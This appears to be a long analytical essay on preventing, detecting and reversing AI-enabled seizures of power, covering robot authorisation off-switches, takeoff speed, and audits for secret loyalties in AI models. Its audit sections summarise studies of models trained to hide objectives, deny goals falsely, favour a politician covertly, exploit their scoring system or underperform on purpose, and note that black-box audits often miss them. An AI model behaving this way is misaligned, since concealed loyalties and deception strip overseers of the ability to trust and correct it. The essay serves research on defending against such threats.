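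The speed of the reforms has also caused concern. *Magyar's constitutional overhaul tests Hungary's path from Orbán era*, from bne IntelliNews, reports that Fidesz calls the reforms revenge and that new term limits would stop 22 of its 52 members of parliament from standing again. Jaraczewski (2026), in *Magyar's Rule of Law Chainsaw Risks Cutting Down the Roots*, calls the dismissals of the president and the chief constitutional judge perilous but necessary. Bianchi and colleagues describe a dilemma in which respecting every rule gives the previous government's allies time to obstruct the new one, but breaking the rules may make the next power grab easier. Magyar has used constitutional amendments, as Orbán did, but a later government with two-thirds of the seats could still cite his example.

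Hungary may become an exception to V-Dem's finding about declines that last more than a decade, though it is too early to know whether the recovery will hold. It is weaker evidence about reversing AI-enabled power grabs, because Orbán had secured his position mostly through laws and appointments, which any party with enough seats could change. Officials counted the votes, Orbán left office, and nobody needed to defeat an army. Robots that obeyed whoever lawfully held office would have passed to Magyar, but if they had been secretly loyal to Orbán, no amendment passed by Magyar's two-thirds majority would have given him control of them.

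### When nobody can refuse

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI could weaken popular control even without a coup. States and economies serve people partly because they depend on human work and cooperation, so the incentive to serve people weakens as AI replaces that work, even if people keep the right to vote. For example, a state that raises most of its revenue from the profits of AI companies has less reason to respond to its citizens than one that taxes their wages. They are mainly concerned with a slow process that nobody needs to plan, but a usurper could exploit the same loss of dependence all at once.

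AI would weaken some of the methods used to reverse past seizures of power more than others. Mass protest would lose much of its force, because obedient machines that replaced workers and soldiers would not strike or change sides. Protest could still alarm foreign governments or divide the usurper's inner circle, but these effects are less reliable sources of pressure than a general strike in a country that needs workers.

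A ruler who loses an election usually leaves because officials, police and soldiers would stop obeying someone who stayed. If AI systems did those jobs and obeyed the ruler anyway, the ruler could cancel the election or ignore the result.

AI might make courts either weaker or stronger in reversing a seizure of power, because judges rely on others to carry out their rulings. If the army's AI obeyed only the president, a ruling against the president would have no effect. If developers had built the AI to stop obeying a commander whom a court had suspended, the court could remove a usurper more reliably than by appealing to officers who might be afraid to act. This would work only if the usurper could not replace the judges or retrain the AI.

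Foreign pressure depends least on the population's ability to refuse, though its strength would depend on which countries have advanced AI of their own.

The public's leverage over a regime would probably disappear gradually. A partly automated regime might still depend on a few thousand people who maintain chips, data centres and the electricity grid. Each of them would have far more bargaining power than an ordinary striker, but a regime can watch, bribe or threaten 5,000 technicians much more easily than five million workers. The historical recovery rate is therefore more relevant to a seizure that happens while automation is partial than to one that happens when the army and the economy already run without human help.

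### Building leverage before the seizure

People who can no longer withhold their labour need another source of leverage, and they have to obtain it before a seizure. One option is to make robot armies depend on continued cooperation, as human armies do. Military robots could require a new digital authorisation every month from several independent bodies, such as a supreme court, a parliamentary committee and regional governments. If those bodies refused, the robots would stop working.

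Requiring more approvals to keep the robots running makes the arrangement safer against a coup but makes it easier for a foreign enemy to disarm the country. If three of five bodies had to approve, a usurper would have to control three to keep the robots running, and a saboteur would also have to control three to shut them down. If four had to approve, the usurper would need to control four, but the saboteur would need only two. The interval between renewals involves a similar tradeoff. Monthly renewal would give a usurper up to a month of unrestricted use, while daily renewal would be safer in a coup but dangerous in a war that disrupted communications.

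A usurper could attack this kind of capacity at several points. Before the seizure, a president could argue that the authorisations endanger national defence, which would be partly true, and ask parliament to abolish them. During the seizure, loyal forces could arrest the people who hold the keys or force them to cooperate. Afterwards, factories under the usurper's control could build robots that don't need authorisation. The authorisations might then give opponents only a few months to act, which would be almost useless unless they had a plan ready.

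Opponents of a lawful government could misuse the same capacity. Members of the key-holding bodies might shut down the army to help their own faction take power, then claim to be defending the constitution. The power to reverse a seizure can closely resemble the power to carry one out. In Hungary, for example, a two-thirds majority allowed Orbán to build his system, and another allowed Magyar to dismantle it.

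Key-holders would therefore need protection from ordinary politics as well as from coups. In 2024 Germany wrote the structure of its Federal Constitutional Court into the constitution, including its 16 judges and their 12-year terms, so that only a two-thirds majority can change it. Bianchi and colleagues recommend such measures to other democracies. The German rule would stop a party with 55 per cent of the seats, but not one with two-thirds, which Fidesz had in 2010. Delaying any change to the key-holding bodies until after the next election, similar to Sweden's rule for constitutional amendments, would also restrain a party with a temporary supermajority. A president who wanted to remove the key-holders legally would have to announce the plan to voters first, though the delay would not stop a usurper who ignored the constitution.

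## How the speed of AI progress changes the balance

Delaying a change until after the next election protects a country only if the election comes before a usurper is entrenched. Any other response to a seizure of power also has to come before then. The time available depends heavily on takeoff speed, which is how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The faster AI improves, the sooner a usurper can do without the people who might refuse to cooperate.

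### Institutions with fixed schedules

If AI made everything ten times faster, usurpers would entrench themselves sooner, but courts would also rule against them sooner, so people would be just as able to undo a seizure of power in time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that the acceleration will be uneven, because people cannot think or learn much faster than they do now and many institutions have rigid schedules. During the pandemic, for example, the US medicines regulator held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because it has to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. A court that must hear both sides would face similar delays even if AI drafted every document in seconds.

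If a usurper needs technology that is six years away at the ordinary pace of progress, doubling the pace would cut the wait to three years. According to Forethought's paper, AI is likely to bring about a century of technological progress in less than a decade, which would cut the six years to about seven months. In the podcast episode *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind described an even faster explosion in AI software, though he doubts it will happen soon. It would fit ten years of progress into six months, so six years' worth would take less than four months.

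The table compares a fast case with a slow one. Entrenchment is equally likely at any time in the three months after a seizure in the fast case, and at any time in the six years after it in the slow case. As in the earlier example, people take two months to recognise the seizure. The response times are illustrative, although Hungary's new parliament took about three months after the 2026 election to pass its large constitutional amendment.

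| Response | Time needed after recognition | Chance of being in time, fast case | Chance of being in time, slow case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court orders a shutdown of the usurper's robots | Two weeks | 17% | 97% |
| Legislature passes and applies an emergency law | Three months | 0% | 93% |
| Voters remove the usurper at the next election | Anything up to four years | Under 1% | 64% |

If AI progress is slow, opponents of a power grab whose court order failed could still try to pass a law, and then to win an election. If progress is fast, they would probably get one attempt at most, and only if the court already had a working off-switch.

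### Software first, robots later

A large lead in AI software doesn't immediately give anyone control of the physical world. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguish an explosion driven by software alone, one in which AI also improves chip technology, and a "full-stack" explosion that also includes chip production. They expect the two types that involve hardware to start more gradually, though these could eventually become very fast too. A software explosion would probably concentrate power in one country or company, while a full-stack explosion would spread it across many countries and industries.

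Building a robot army could take longer than developing the software to run it. A group with 10,000 robots that wants a million must double its stock between six and seven times. This takes more than six years if factories can double the stock every year, and still takes 20 months if they can double it every three months. A usurper can't become entrenched until everything essential is ready, so having the software in four months doesn't help much if the robots take 20.

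A software explosion could therefore make it much easier to seize power without making the seizure permanent much sooner, because whoever took power would still need people to do physical work. The ability to reverse a seizure would be especially valuable in this situation, even though AI would be improving extremely fast.

If the army already has a million robots, a usurper can hack them instead of building new ones, so the date of a software explosion matters as well as its speed. Erdil expects AI in 2027 to control robots that do simple physical jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. A usurper that year would be short of physical labour, but one with the same software ten years later might be able to take over an army that was already automated. Very capable AI might also persuade, pay or frighten people into doing the physical work. That could be enough for a while, but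 those people could still change sides.

### How fast AI is improving

In November 2026, OpenAI released evidence on the speed of AI progress. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), reports how well the company's models predict unseen text after pretraining, the first and largely general stage of training. "Loss" measures the prediction errors, so lower is better. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the results for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Across 13 models, one measure of loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

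Pretraining loss leaves out the gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks and are rewarded for doing them well, so it does not show that AI is becoming more capable seven times as fast. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. The blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from other sources. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), two broad indices of capability show no break like the one in the loss data.

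The sudden improvement may also have been a one-off. In a LessWrong comment, *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. gw treats this as the default explanation, not as an established fact. If it is right, progress should slow again once OpenAI has caught up, and the data would be poor evidence that reversal windows will shrink to months.

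METR also examined how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. It estimates that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, though anything from 1.3 to three times would be unsurprising, and guesses that AI causes perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration, as reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). Outsiders cannot fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

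The cause of the speed-up matters because if AI is doing the extra research, better AI will speed up research further, and none of the other possible causes reinforces itself in this way. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more computing power for their experiments, and that accounting for this brings AI's share of the speed-up below half. Tadepalli uses a model in which the rate of progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45, so doubling it through labour alone takes about 3.5 times as much labour. If computing power also doubles, twice as much labour is enough.

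In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024 that now covers the METR findings, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2024) doubts that coding assistance is the main cause of the faster improvement. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason at length. Anthropic's models did the same in late 2025, perhaps because Anthropic got the benefit of this training later.

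Davidson's *Updates from METR report* (November 2026) took a middle position. It greatly shortened the expected time until AI fully automates AI research, but only moderately raised the chance that progress would then keep accelerating. Anthropic's progress sped up without faster growth in its training compute, which counts against the view that extra research labour is almost useless without extra chips. A chip shortage could still cap progress at several times today's pace. In the earlier example, a cap of five times would mean that a technology six years away arrives in about 14 months, too soon for most elections but with time for courts and many legislatures to act.

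Forecasts differ even more than interpretations of the data. In the debate that Patel hosted on 27 November, Erdil gave a chance of around 20 per cent to an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI better than any human expert, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gave it above 50 per cent. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. Lifland and colleagues expect AI to replace even the best human AI researchers in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down, but Kokotajlo is one of those colleagues, so their forecast doesn't independently support his.

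Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress and found that almost everyone had expected too little. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The main exceptions were the leaders of AI companies, who were slightly too optimistic. Even if full automation comes late, a usurper can seize a state before AI outperforms people in every profession.

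### Institutions that set the pace

People who expect a very fast takeoff tend to want action before it starts. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, gives about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down. He thinks present governance is probably too immature to detect problems and respond properly, and argues that AI companies should pause further algorithmic progress until they can secure their models and research secrets. He is discussing AI taking power for itself, but the reasoning also applies to humans who use AI to seize power, because in either case only measures taken beforehand can help if the crisis moves faster than people can recognize it and respond.

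Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, take a different view of speed. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think society will change only as fast as people and organisations do. AI may speed up drug discovery, for instance, while clinical trials still take years. This view leads them to a different priority, resilience, which they call the most neglected defence against AI risks and want to make central. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, which is another reason to prepare for harm instead of relying on keeping the models from people who would misuse them.

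They also doubt that AI is close to automating AI research. They argue that most tests use tasks where success is easy to verify, and that AI does much worse on open-ended ones. In their first tests of whether AI agents could conduct open-ended research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. These are early results, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the tests as models improve. Narayanan has separately pointed to software companies where AI now writes nearly all the code. These companies ship software somewhat faster but still need engineers.

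These bottlenecks would slow a usurper's use of AI less than a hospital's. Regulation, professional norms and political opposition all delay the adoption of AI, among other things, and a government that has just abolished the opposition can ignore all three. It would still need time to build factories, train technicians and fix faults in new systems, such as one for collecting taxes. Courts and legislatures, meanwhile, remain subject to every delay that Kapoor and colleagues describe. Slow institutions are therefore reassuring only if the usurper depends on them at least as much as the people trying to remove the usurper do. The institutional reforms that Kapoor and colleagues call for could help, for example by letting a court act in two days instead of two weeks.

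### Does a fast takeoff favour prevention?

The expected-loss formula gives a more complicated answer than the obvious rule that a fast takeoff favours prevention and a slow one favours reversal. The next table keeps the formula's original values except for *r*, the chance of reversal after a seizure. The response is the two-week court order, which works 40 per cent of the time if it comes before entrenchment. The same money can reduce the chance that an attempt succeeds from 0.5 to 0.45, make the response a month quicker, or make a timely response work 50 per cent of the time.

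| Loss averted by | Entrenchment within one month | Within three months | Within six years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| A quicker response | 0 | 1.27 | 0.05 |
| A stronger response | 0 | 0.16 | 0.92 |

If entrenchment comes within a month of the seizure, only investment in prevention is useful, because even the quicker response takes six weeks. If entrenchment takes three months, the best investment is in a faster response, which might mean better monitoring or a court order drafted in advance. If it takes six years, there is plenty of time to respond, so it is better to make the response stronger, perhaps by uniting the opposition or protecting the courts. Speeding up a response is most valuable when it would otherwise come slightly too late. The three options will not really cost the same, but this pattern doesn't depend on the exact figures.

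The rule also assumes that preventive safeguards keep working while AI changes. Suppose auditors need a year to develop a method for finding secret loyalties, and it works on the models that existed when they began and on the next two generations. If a new generation appears every year, they can use the method for two years after they finish it, but if one appears every two months, the method is obsolete six months before it is ready. A fast takeoff leaves no time to repair a safeguard that fails, so it favours only safeguards that people have already installed and tested.

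Some safeguards should stay effective longer than others as AI improves. A rule that no general may command more than 50 armed robots doesn't depend on how capable the robots are, provided they obey it, and a digital fingerprint still reveals whether somebody has altered a model. Tests of a model's behaviour are more fragile, because a more capable model may recognise them. The ability to reverse a power grab also has to be renewed, because an off-switch in this year's drones won't stop next year's unless somebody installs it in those too.

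Another option is to delay AI progress until safeguards are ready. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes Pachocki's proposal that AI companies adopt common limits, based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and cross each one only when they are good enough at understanding and monitoring AI. This would give auditors time to catch up, and would lengthen the reversal window if it delayed the technology that usurpers need. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, sees drawbacks in basing a limit on loss, such as that a company could stay within it and get more out of reinforcement learning instead. A bigger problem for preventing power grabs is that a government could lift the limits for its own project the day after seizing power.

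Governments have to choose without knowing how fast the takeoff will be, and therefore which column of the table applies. If entrenchment within three months and within six years are equally likely, prevention averts 0.78 on average, a quicker response 0.66 and a stronger response 0.54. Prevention has the highest average because it is fairly useful in both cases, although it is not the best choice in either. This is a better argument for prevention than the claim that takeoff will certainly be fast, but it depends on the safeguards continuing to work. If a fast takeoff made the new safeguards obsolete more than about 27 per cent of the time, the quicker response would avert more on average.

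The think tank RAND has reached a related conclusion about US strategy towards superintelligence. According to *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026), it recommends spending money now to preserve options, including on "break-glass" plans for responding to crises. But RAND's aims include preserving a US geopolitical advantage, and a plan held only by the executive would be useless against a president who was trying to seize power. Courts, legislators and regional governments would need their own copies of a plan for responding to power grabs, and would have to rehearse it often enough to carry it out in days.

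## Whether a power grab can be detected in time

A plan for responding to a power grab is useless until somebody realises it is time to use it. Courts and legislators might discover the grab while the usurpers are still preparing it, on the day of the takeover, or not at all, and different measures work in each case.

### When the alarm sounds

Suppose an inspector finds that a company has trained the army's new drones to obey the company's chief executive. This discovery can help with both prevention and reversal. The army can refuse to deploy the drones, and if the executive seizes power some other way, the opposition will have had time to prepare.

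If nobody notices a power grab until drones surround parliament, every safeguard that needed a warning has failed. But the seizure is then obvious to the whole country, so opponents recognise it immediately and the ability to reverse it keeps its full value.

A power grab could also stay hidden after it succeeds. Ministers might keep holding meetings and signing orders without knowing that the AI systems that draft their options and carry out their decisions serve somebody else. People who don't know this has happened won't organise resistance. The only measures that still help are standing limits on power, which apply whether or not anyone suspects a plot. For example, if an army caps the number of robots one officer may command, a secret takeover is harder even if the plotters hide their intentions from every inspector. Inspectors still have to check that the army respects the cap, but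 they can do that by counting each officer's robots.

Some measures that resemble standing limits depend on someone noticing the power grab. For example, robots could be built to stop working unless a court renews their authorisation every month, but judges who suspect nothing will keep renewing it.

The table compares three ways to spend the same money, using values from the original example of the expected-loss formula. Better monitoring lowers *s*, the chance that an attempt succeeds, from 0.5 to 0.45, but only if the preparations are visible. A standing limit lowers *s* to 0.47 in every case. Reversal capacity raises *r*, the chance of removing the group, from 0.2 to 0.3, but if the grab stays hidden, *r* is zero regardless of spending.

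| Loss averted by | Visible early | Hidden until the seizure, then open | Hidden throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better monitoring | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| A standing limit | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Reversal capacity | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |

The standing limit is the only option that works when people can't see the seizure, though it is never the best choice when they can. With these numbers, it averts more loss on average than reversal capacity if a grab has more than about a 44 per cent chance of staying hidden throughout. A military coup seems unlikely to have that high a chance, but a secret loyalty spread through a government's AI systems might, so the choice depends heavily on how well auditors can find one.

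### What auditors have found

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes an early test in which four teams tried to work out what was wrong with a model trained to pursue a concealed objective. The objective was to exploit flaws in the system that scored the model's answers. The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and training data succeeded. The fourth team, which could only exchange messages with the model, failed.

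That objective was not a loyalty to anyone, but *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) studied models with a secret loyalty. These fairly small models favoured one politician in narrow circumstances and otherwise behaved like ordinary assistants. Auditors tried to uncover the loyalty with five black-box techniques, which use only the model's responses. None worked unless the auditors already knew which politician the model served, and even then none succeeded in more than 17 per cent of attempts. Telling the auditors when the loyalty appeared, but not whom it served, didn't help.

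Checking the training data went better. Lamerton and Roger had another AI system rate samples of the data by how concerning they were. When an eighth of the data was tainted, five of the seven samples given the highest rating were tainted. When about 3 per cent was tainted, one of the three samples given that rating was. These numbers are tiny, but one genuine find is enough to start an investigation. Lamerton and Roger warn that a more sophisticated attacker might get past this check too.

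In a larger comparison, *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. An AI investigator that could only chat with the models identified the behaviour 35.5 per cent of the time. The best extra tool raised this to 58 per cent. On the models that resisted auditing most, the average across all tools was 22 per cent. The scoring was lenient, because the investigator could submit ten guesses and needed only one to be right.

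*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports a newer method that worked on all seven AuditBench models tested. The researchers had dropped six of the original 13 because they did not show their hidden behaviour clearly enough. This makes the test cleaner, but someone planning a power grab would want a model that rarely shows its loyalty to them.

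The most encouraging result comes from probes, small programs that examine a model's internal activity for signs that it is saying something it believes to be false. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes and tested them on eight models that had hidden goals and denied having them. For five of the eight, a probe comparing a false denial with an honest one identified the false one between 90 and 99.7 per cent of the time.

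One of these models steered business customers, but not users of the free version, towards a fictional cloud company. When the model believed it was talking to a business customer, the probe caught 94 per cent of its false denials and wrongly flagged only 2 per cent of honest ones. The probe caught only 2 per cent of false denials when the model believed it was talking to a free user. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that in the free setting the model may not, in a sense, believe that it has the goal. Auditors who test an army's AI in peacetime could likewise miss a loyalty that matters only in a constitutional crisis.

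### Knowing what to look for

In these experiments, auditors did much better when they knew roughly what to look for. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked each model about a specific goal. *Who's the Evil Twin?* (2025), which reports similar contests, also found that effective audits of language models needed some hints about the bad behaviour.

*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that auditors can supply their own hints about whom an AI might secretly serve, because every secret loyalty has a beneficiary and few people are both powerful enough and well placed enough to be one. It lists about 25 high-priority suspects, mainly senior officials and the heads of AI companies, and another 500 to 2,000 if auditors include every insider with access to the training systems.

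Auditors could therefore test for loyalty to each suspect in turn. Lamerton and Roger describe doing this by comparing a model's behaviour across possible beneficiaries and circumstances. With 25 suspects, 100 circumstances and 20 test conversations for each combination, an audit would take 50,000 conversations. With 2,000 suspects, it would take four million. Lamerton and Roger think that trying every combination would be too expensive even for a moderately broad list. Falling computing costs could change that, but the audit would still miss a loyalty that appears only in a circumstance not on the list.

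Comparing a model's answers to nearly identical prompts may reveal a secret loyalty better than asking about it directly. *A framework for detecting secret loyalties in AI* describes one participant's entry in a July 2026 hackathon. The model's answers denied any hidden agenda, but they were much more lenient toward one company when the same business problem was presented twice with only the company's name changed. This was a weekend's work on one small model, so it is only a hint that the approach is worth testing properly.

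The LessWrong essay also suggests having models from different companies check one another's work, since a single plotter is unlikely to have corrupted all of them. It acknowledges that this fails if one company pulls far ahead, which it describes as more likely than not. No equally capable model would then be available to do the checking.

Plotters could also corrupt the auditing tools. Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, call for more technical research on defences. Their summary, *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, advises governments to get their evaluation tools from a different source than the systems they evaluate. The auditors need independence as well, because an auditor who works for the president may be good at catching a disloyal company but is badly placed to report the president. Policy Gradients' *Conflict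 of Interest* points out that nobody currently checks the US government's AI for loyalty to officials of the executive branch, and proposes a technical team that answers to Congress.

### AI that never leaves the company

In July 2025, outsiders noticed that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's opinions before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said it had not intended this. Outsiders could discover the behavior because xAI had released the model to the public.

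Nobody outside xAI could have discovered it in a model that only the company's staff used. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) explains that AI companies use their most advanced systems internally first, especially to speed up their own research, and may increasingly keep them there to protect a lead over competitors. Customers, journalists and academics can't test a system kept inside a company, and they can't safely infer what it can do from the products on sale, because it may be more capable and have fewer restrictions. Stix and colleagues warn that a company whose internal AI improves rapidly could accumulate power undetected, and that this could eventually disrupt democratic institutions.

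Stix and colleagues acknowledge that very little public information exists about how companies use AI internally, so much of this concern is about what might be happening. That lack of information also makes a power grab hard to detect. If a chief executive replaced the safety team with obedient AI, fewer employees could raise the alarm, and the public would see the same products as before.

Outsiders have some ways to learn about AI systems that companies use internally. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 existing and proposed legal texts in the United States and the European Union and found that most use the word "deploy" in a way that could cover internal use. If courts accepted that reading, regulators might be able to demand information without a new law. Stix and colleagues also recommend that, before using a system internally, companies tell selected staff and government agencies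 what it can do and what safeguards it has.

This would make a coup by a company easier to detect, but a president planning a coup would also learn which company had the most useful AI. Sending the same information to a legislative committee would reduce this danger, although every extra recipient might leak it to a competitor or a foreign government.

### Steps that everyone can see

A head of government may not need to hide a power grab. Presidents already command the army and the intelligence services, and people expect them to act quickly in an emergency such as a sudden leap in AI. A president might put the strongest AI systems under central control to protect them from foreign spies, suspend outside audits to keep military secrets, and give the army's robots a shorter chain of command. Each step has a respectable reason and may well be legal. Courts often defer to the executive on national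 security, and a subordinate who refuses an ambiguous order takes a large personal risk to stop something that might be harmless.

The president may not have a plan at the start. A president who only wants to manage the crisis could take the same steps, and realise later that nobody is left who could enforce an election result. Investigators who look for a conspiracy would find nothing, because there isn't one yet. They would do better to track what each person could command and who could stop that person.

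The political scientist Nancy Bermeo described this process without AI in *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016). Her term, executive aggrandizement, means much the same as Davidson's executive coup, and her examples included Turkey and Ecuador. A military coup gives the opposition a single shocking event to rally people around on the first day, but Bermeo observed that these slow slides often lack such an event.

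Observers can also miss the pattern by judging each step separately. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that a president intends to seize power. Suppose also that, in a crisis, an honest president would take each of five steps half the time, and a usurper would take each 90 per cent of the time. Seeing one step raises the chance from 2 to only 3.5 per cent, which is hardly enough to justify an accusation. Seeing all five raises it to 28 per cent. This calculation assumes that an honest president decides on each step independently. A real war could give an honest president good reasons for all five, in which case seeing them all would be much weaker evidence.

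However, the evidence doesn't fully support the argument that nobody would notice until too late. Popular resistance defeated some of the presidents who tried to evade their term limits, even though those presidents acted mostly within the law. Ambiguity gives a leader more time, but opponents can still recognise a power grab.

People who recognise a power grab must also be willing to act against it. Matthew Graham and Milan Svolik measured this willingness among American voters in *Democracy in America?* (2020). They asked a nationally representative sample to choose between invented candidates, some of whom held undemocratic positions, such as ignoring court rulings by judges from the other party or closing polling stations in areas that supported their opponents. Candidates who held such a position lost about 11.7 per cent of the vote on average. In contests with combinations of party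 and policy typical of real elections, the loss was 3.5 per cent.

A candidate heading for 54 per cent of the vote would lose after the larger penalty but still win after the smaller one. The voters in this experiment also read exactly what each candidate proposed, so they didn't have to detect anything. In a real campaign, the candidate would deny the proposal, and many newspapers might support the denial.

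These results apply to elections and to fairly limited abuses. Someone who votes for a candidate despite a plan to close polling stations might still protest if that candidate cancelled an election. A penalty of 3.5 per cent can also decide a close election. But the experiment suggests that a better-informed public will not reliably stop a leader many people otherwise support. Judges, officers and legislators may be a better audience for an early warning, because a few of them can act without waiting for a majority of voters to change sides.

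### Helping people understand events

In an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in December 2025, Rose Hadshar told Zershaaneh Qureshi that she was very uncertain about priorities but, if she had to choose one, would choose improving people's understanding of what is happening. Her examples include more transparency from AI companies, AI tools for fact-checking and forecasting, and access to the best models for courts, legislatures and investigative journalists.

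Her main reason is that such measures would be useful in many scenarios. An audit for secret loyalties helps only if somebody has planted one, while a journalist with good tools and sources might expose a secret loyalty, a president's illegal order or a company quietly buying up an industry. Hadshar also expects that a power grab might come only at the end of a long and messy process. By then, plans for protecting today's institutions could be irrelevant, but a general ability to understand events is less likely to be out of date.

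This is a good argument for including such measures in any plan, but a weaker one for relying on them, because understanding makes other measures more valuable but does little alone. If people recognise half of all power grabs in time to respond, raising this to three-quarters makes every measure that depends on recognition 50% more effective. If they have no means of responding, it achieves nothing. Hadshar's preferred tools could also fail during a power grab, since a fact-checking system built on a secretly loyal model would mislead the journalists who trusted it. She notes that tools that help people coordinate would also help plotters.

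She also worries that audits may shift power from one potential usurper to another. A company might secretly build a way to disable its systems if the government tried to use them in a coup, and an audit that removed every hidden loyalty would remove this check. However, the company could use the same mechanism for a coup of its own.

### The cost of false alarms

Better detection usually means more false alarms. The AI investigator in AuditBench identified 22 per cent of behaviours instead of 35.5 per cent when it used a tool meant to make models more honest, partly because the models confessed to faults they didn't have. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a contest at the UK's AI Security Institute in which one team trained some models to underperform deliberately on tests and others as decoys. Either kind could have distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives.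 Sheshadri and colleagues report that black-box access was not enough to identify the underperforming models.

False alarms outnumber real ones when secret loyalties are rare. Suppose ten models in 1,000 have a secret loyalty, and an auditor uses a test as accurate as the best result that Hollinsworth and colleagues got with business customers. The test would flag about nine of the ten disloyal models and about 20 of the 990 loyal ones, so only about a third of the flagged models would be disloyal. If the auditor then ran a second test on the flagged models, equally accurate and independent of the first, about 96 per cent of the models flagged by both would be disloyal. A second test that relied on the same internal signals as the first would add much less.

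False alarms about people can do more damage than false alarms about models. If an opposition calls every emergency measure a coup, fewer people will listen to the next warning. A president could also invent a plot by an AI company as an excuse to take over the company.

How sure people need to be that an alarm is true depends on how they plan to respond. Suppose that delaying a purchase of drones does 1 unit of harm if the alarm is false and prevents 9 units if it is true. The delay is worthwhile whenever the chance that the alarm is true exceeds 10 per cent. If disabling the whole army would do 27 units of harm when the alarm is false and prevent the same 9 units when it is true, the chance would have to exceed 75 per cent. An army whose alarm has a one-in-three chance of being true should therefore delay the purchase and order a second audit, but keep its existing robots running.

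## How the number of actors changes the balance

When more people could seize power, an auditor has more suspects to test for. But powerful people watch one another, and some of them could help remove whoever succeeded. Whether a country is safer with few powerful actors or many depends on how many could attempt a power grab, how many accomplices each would need, and how many people outside the plot could reverse it.

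### Plotters, accomplices and opponents

Suppose a president, a general and the heads of three AI companies could each attempt a power grab, and each has a 4 per cent chance of succeeding. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that all five fail is 0.96^5, or about 82 per cent, so the chance of at least one seizure is about 18 per cent. With only two actors, it is about 8 per cent.

On these figures, a government should want as few people as possible to have the means to attempt a grab, as long as each one's chance of success stays the same. But actors of similar strength get in one another's way, so removing some would leave the rest with fewer rivals. If going from five actors to two raised each one's chance from 4 per cent to more than about 9.7 per cent, a seizure would become more likely.

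The actors' chances of success may also rise and fall together. A war might push an army to automate hastily, which would create openings for the president, the general and all the army's suppliers. The chance of at least one seizure would then be lower than 18 per cent, because successes would tend to overlap, but opponents might have to deal with several plots at once.

AI could greatly reduce the number of accomplices a plot needs. Suppose each person who knows about a plot has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it. A plot that needs 100 people then has a 13 per cent chance of staying secret, one that needs ten has an 82 per cent chance, and one that needs three has a 94 per cent chance. Forethought points out that a group with exclusive access to advanced AI could develop autonomous weapons without employing anyone who might blow the whistle, and that the leader of a coup could later replace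 even loyal supporters. Having fewer people involved would make a power grab harder to prevent, because fewer might report it or refuse to take part, and harder to reverse, because fewer insiders might change sides.

More potential opponents make reversal more likely. If one outside body has a 10 per cent chance of removing a usurper, the chance that at least one of five such bodies succeeds is 41 per cent, provided they don't all fail for the same reason.

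### Weakest links and best shots

Prevention and reversal also differ in how individual efforts add up. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, studied public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they helped to provide them. Economists had usually assumed that a community gets the sum of its members' contributions, but Hirshleifer considered two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, the community gets only the smallest contribution, as when each household maintains one section of a flood wall and the water comes over the lowest section. Under the best-shot rule, it gets only the largest, as when several laboratories look for a vaccine and one good vaccine is enough.

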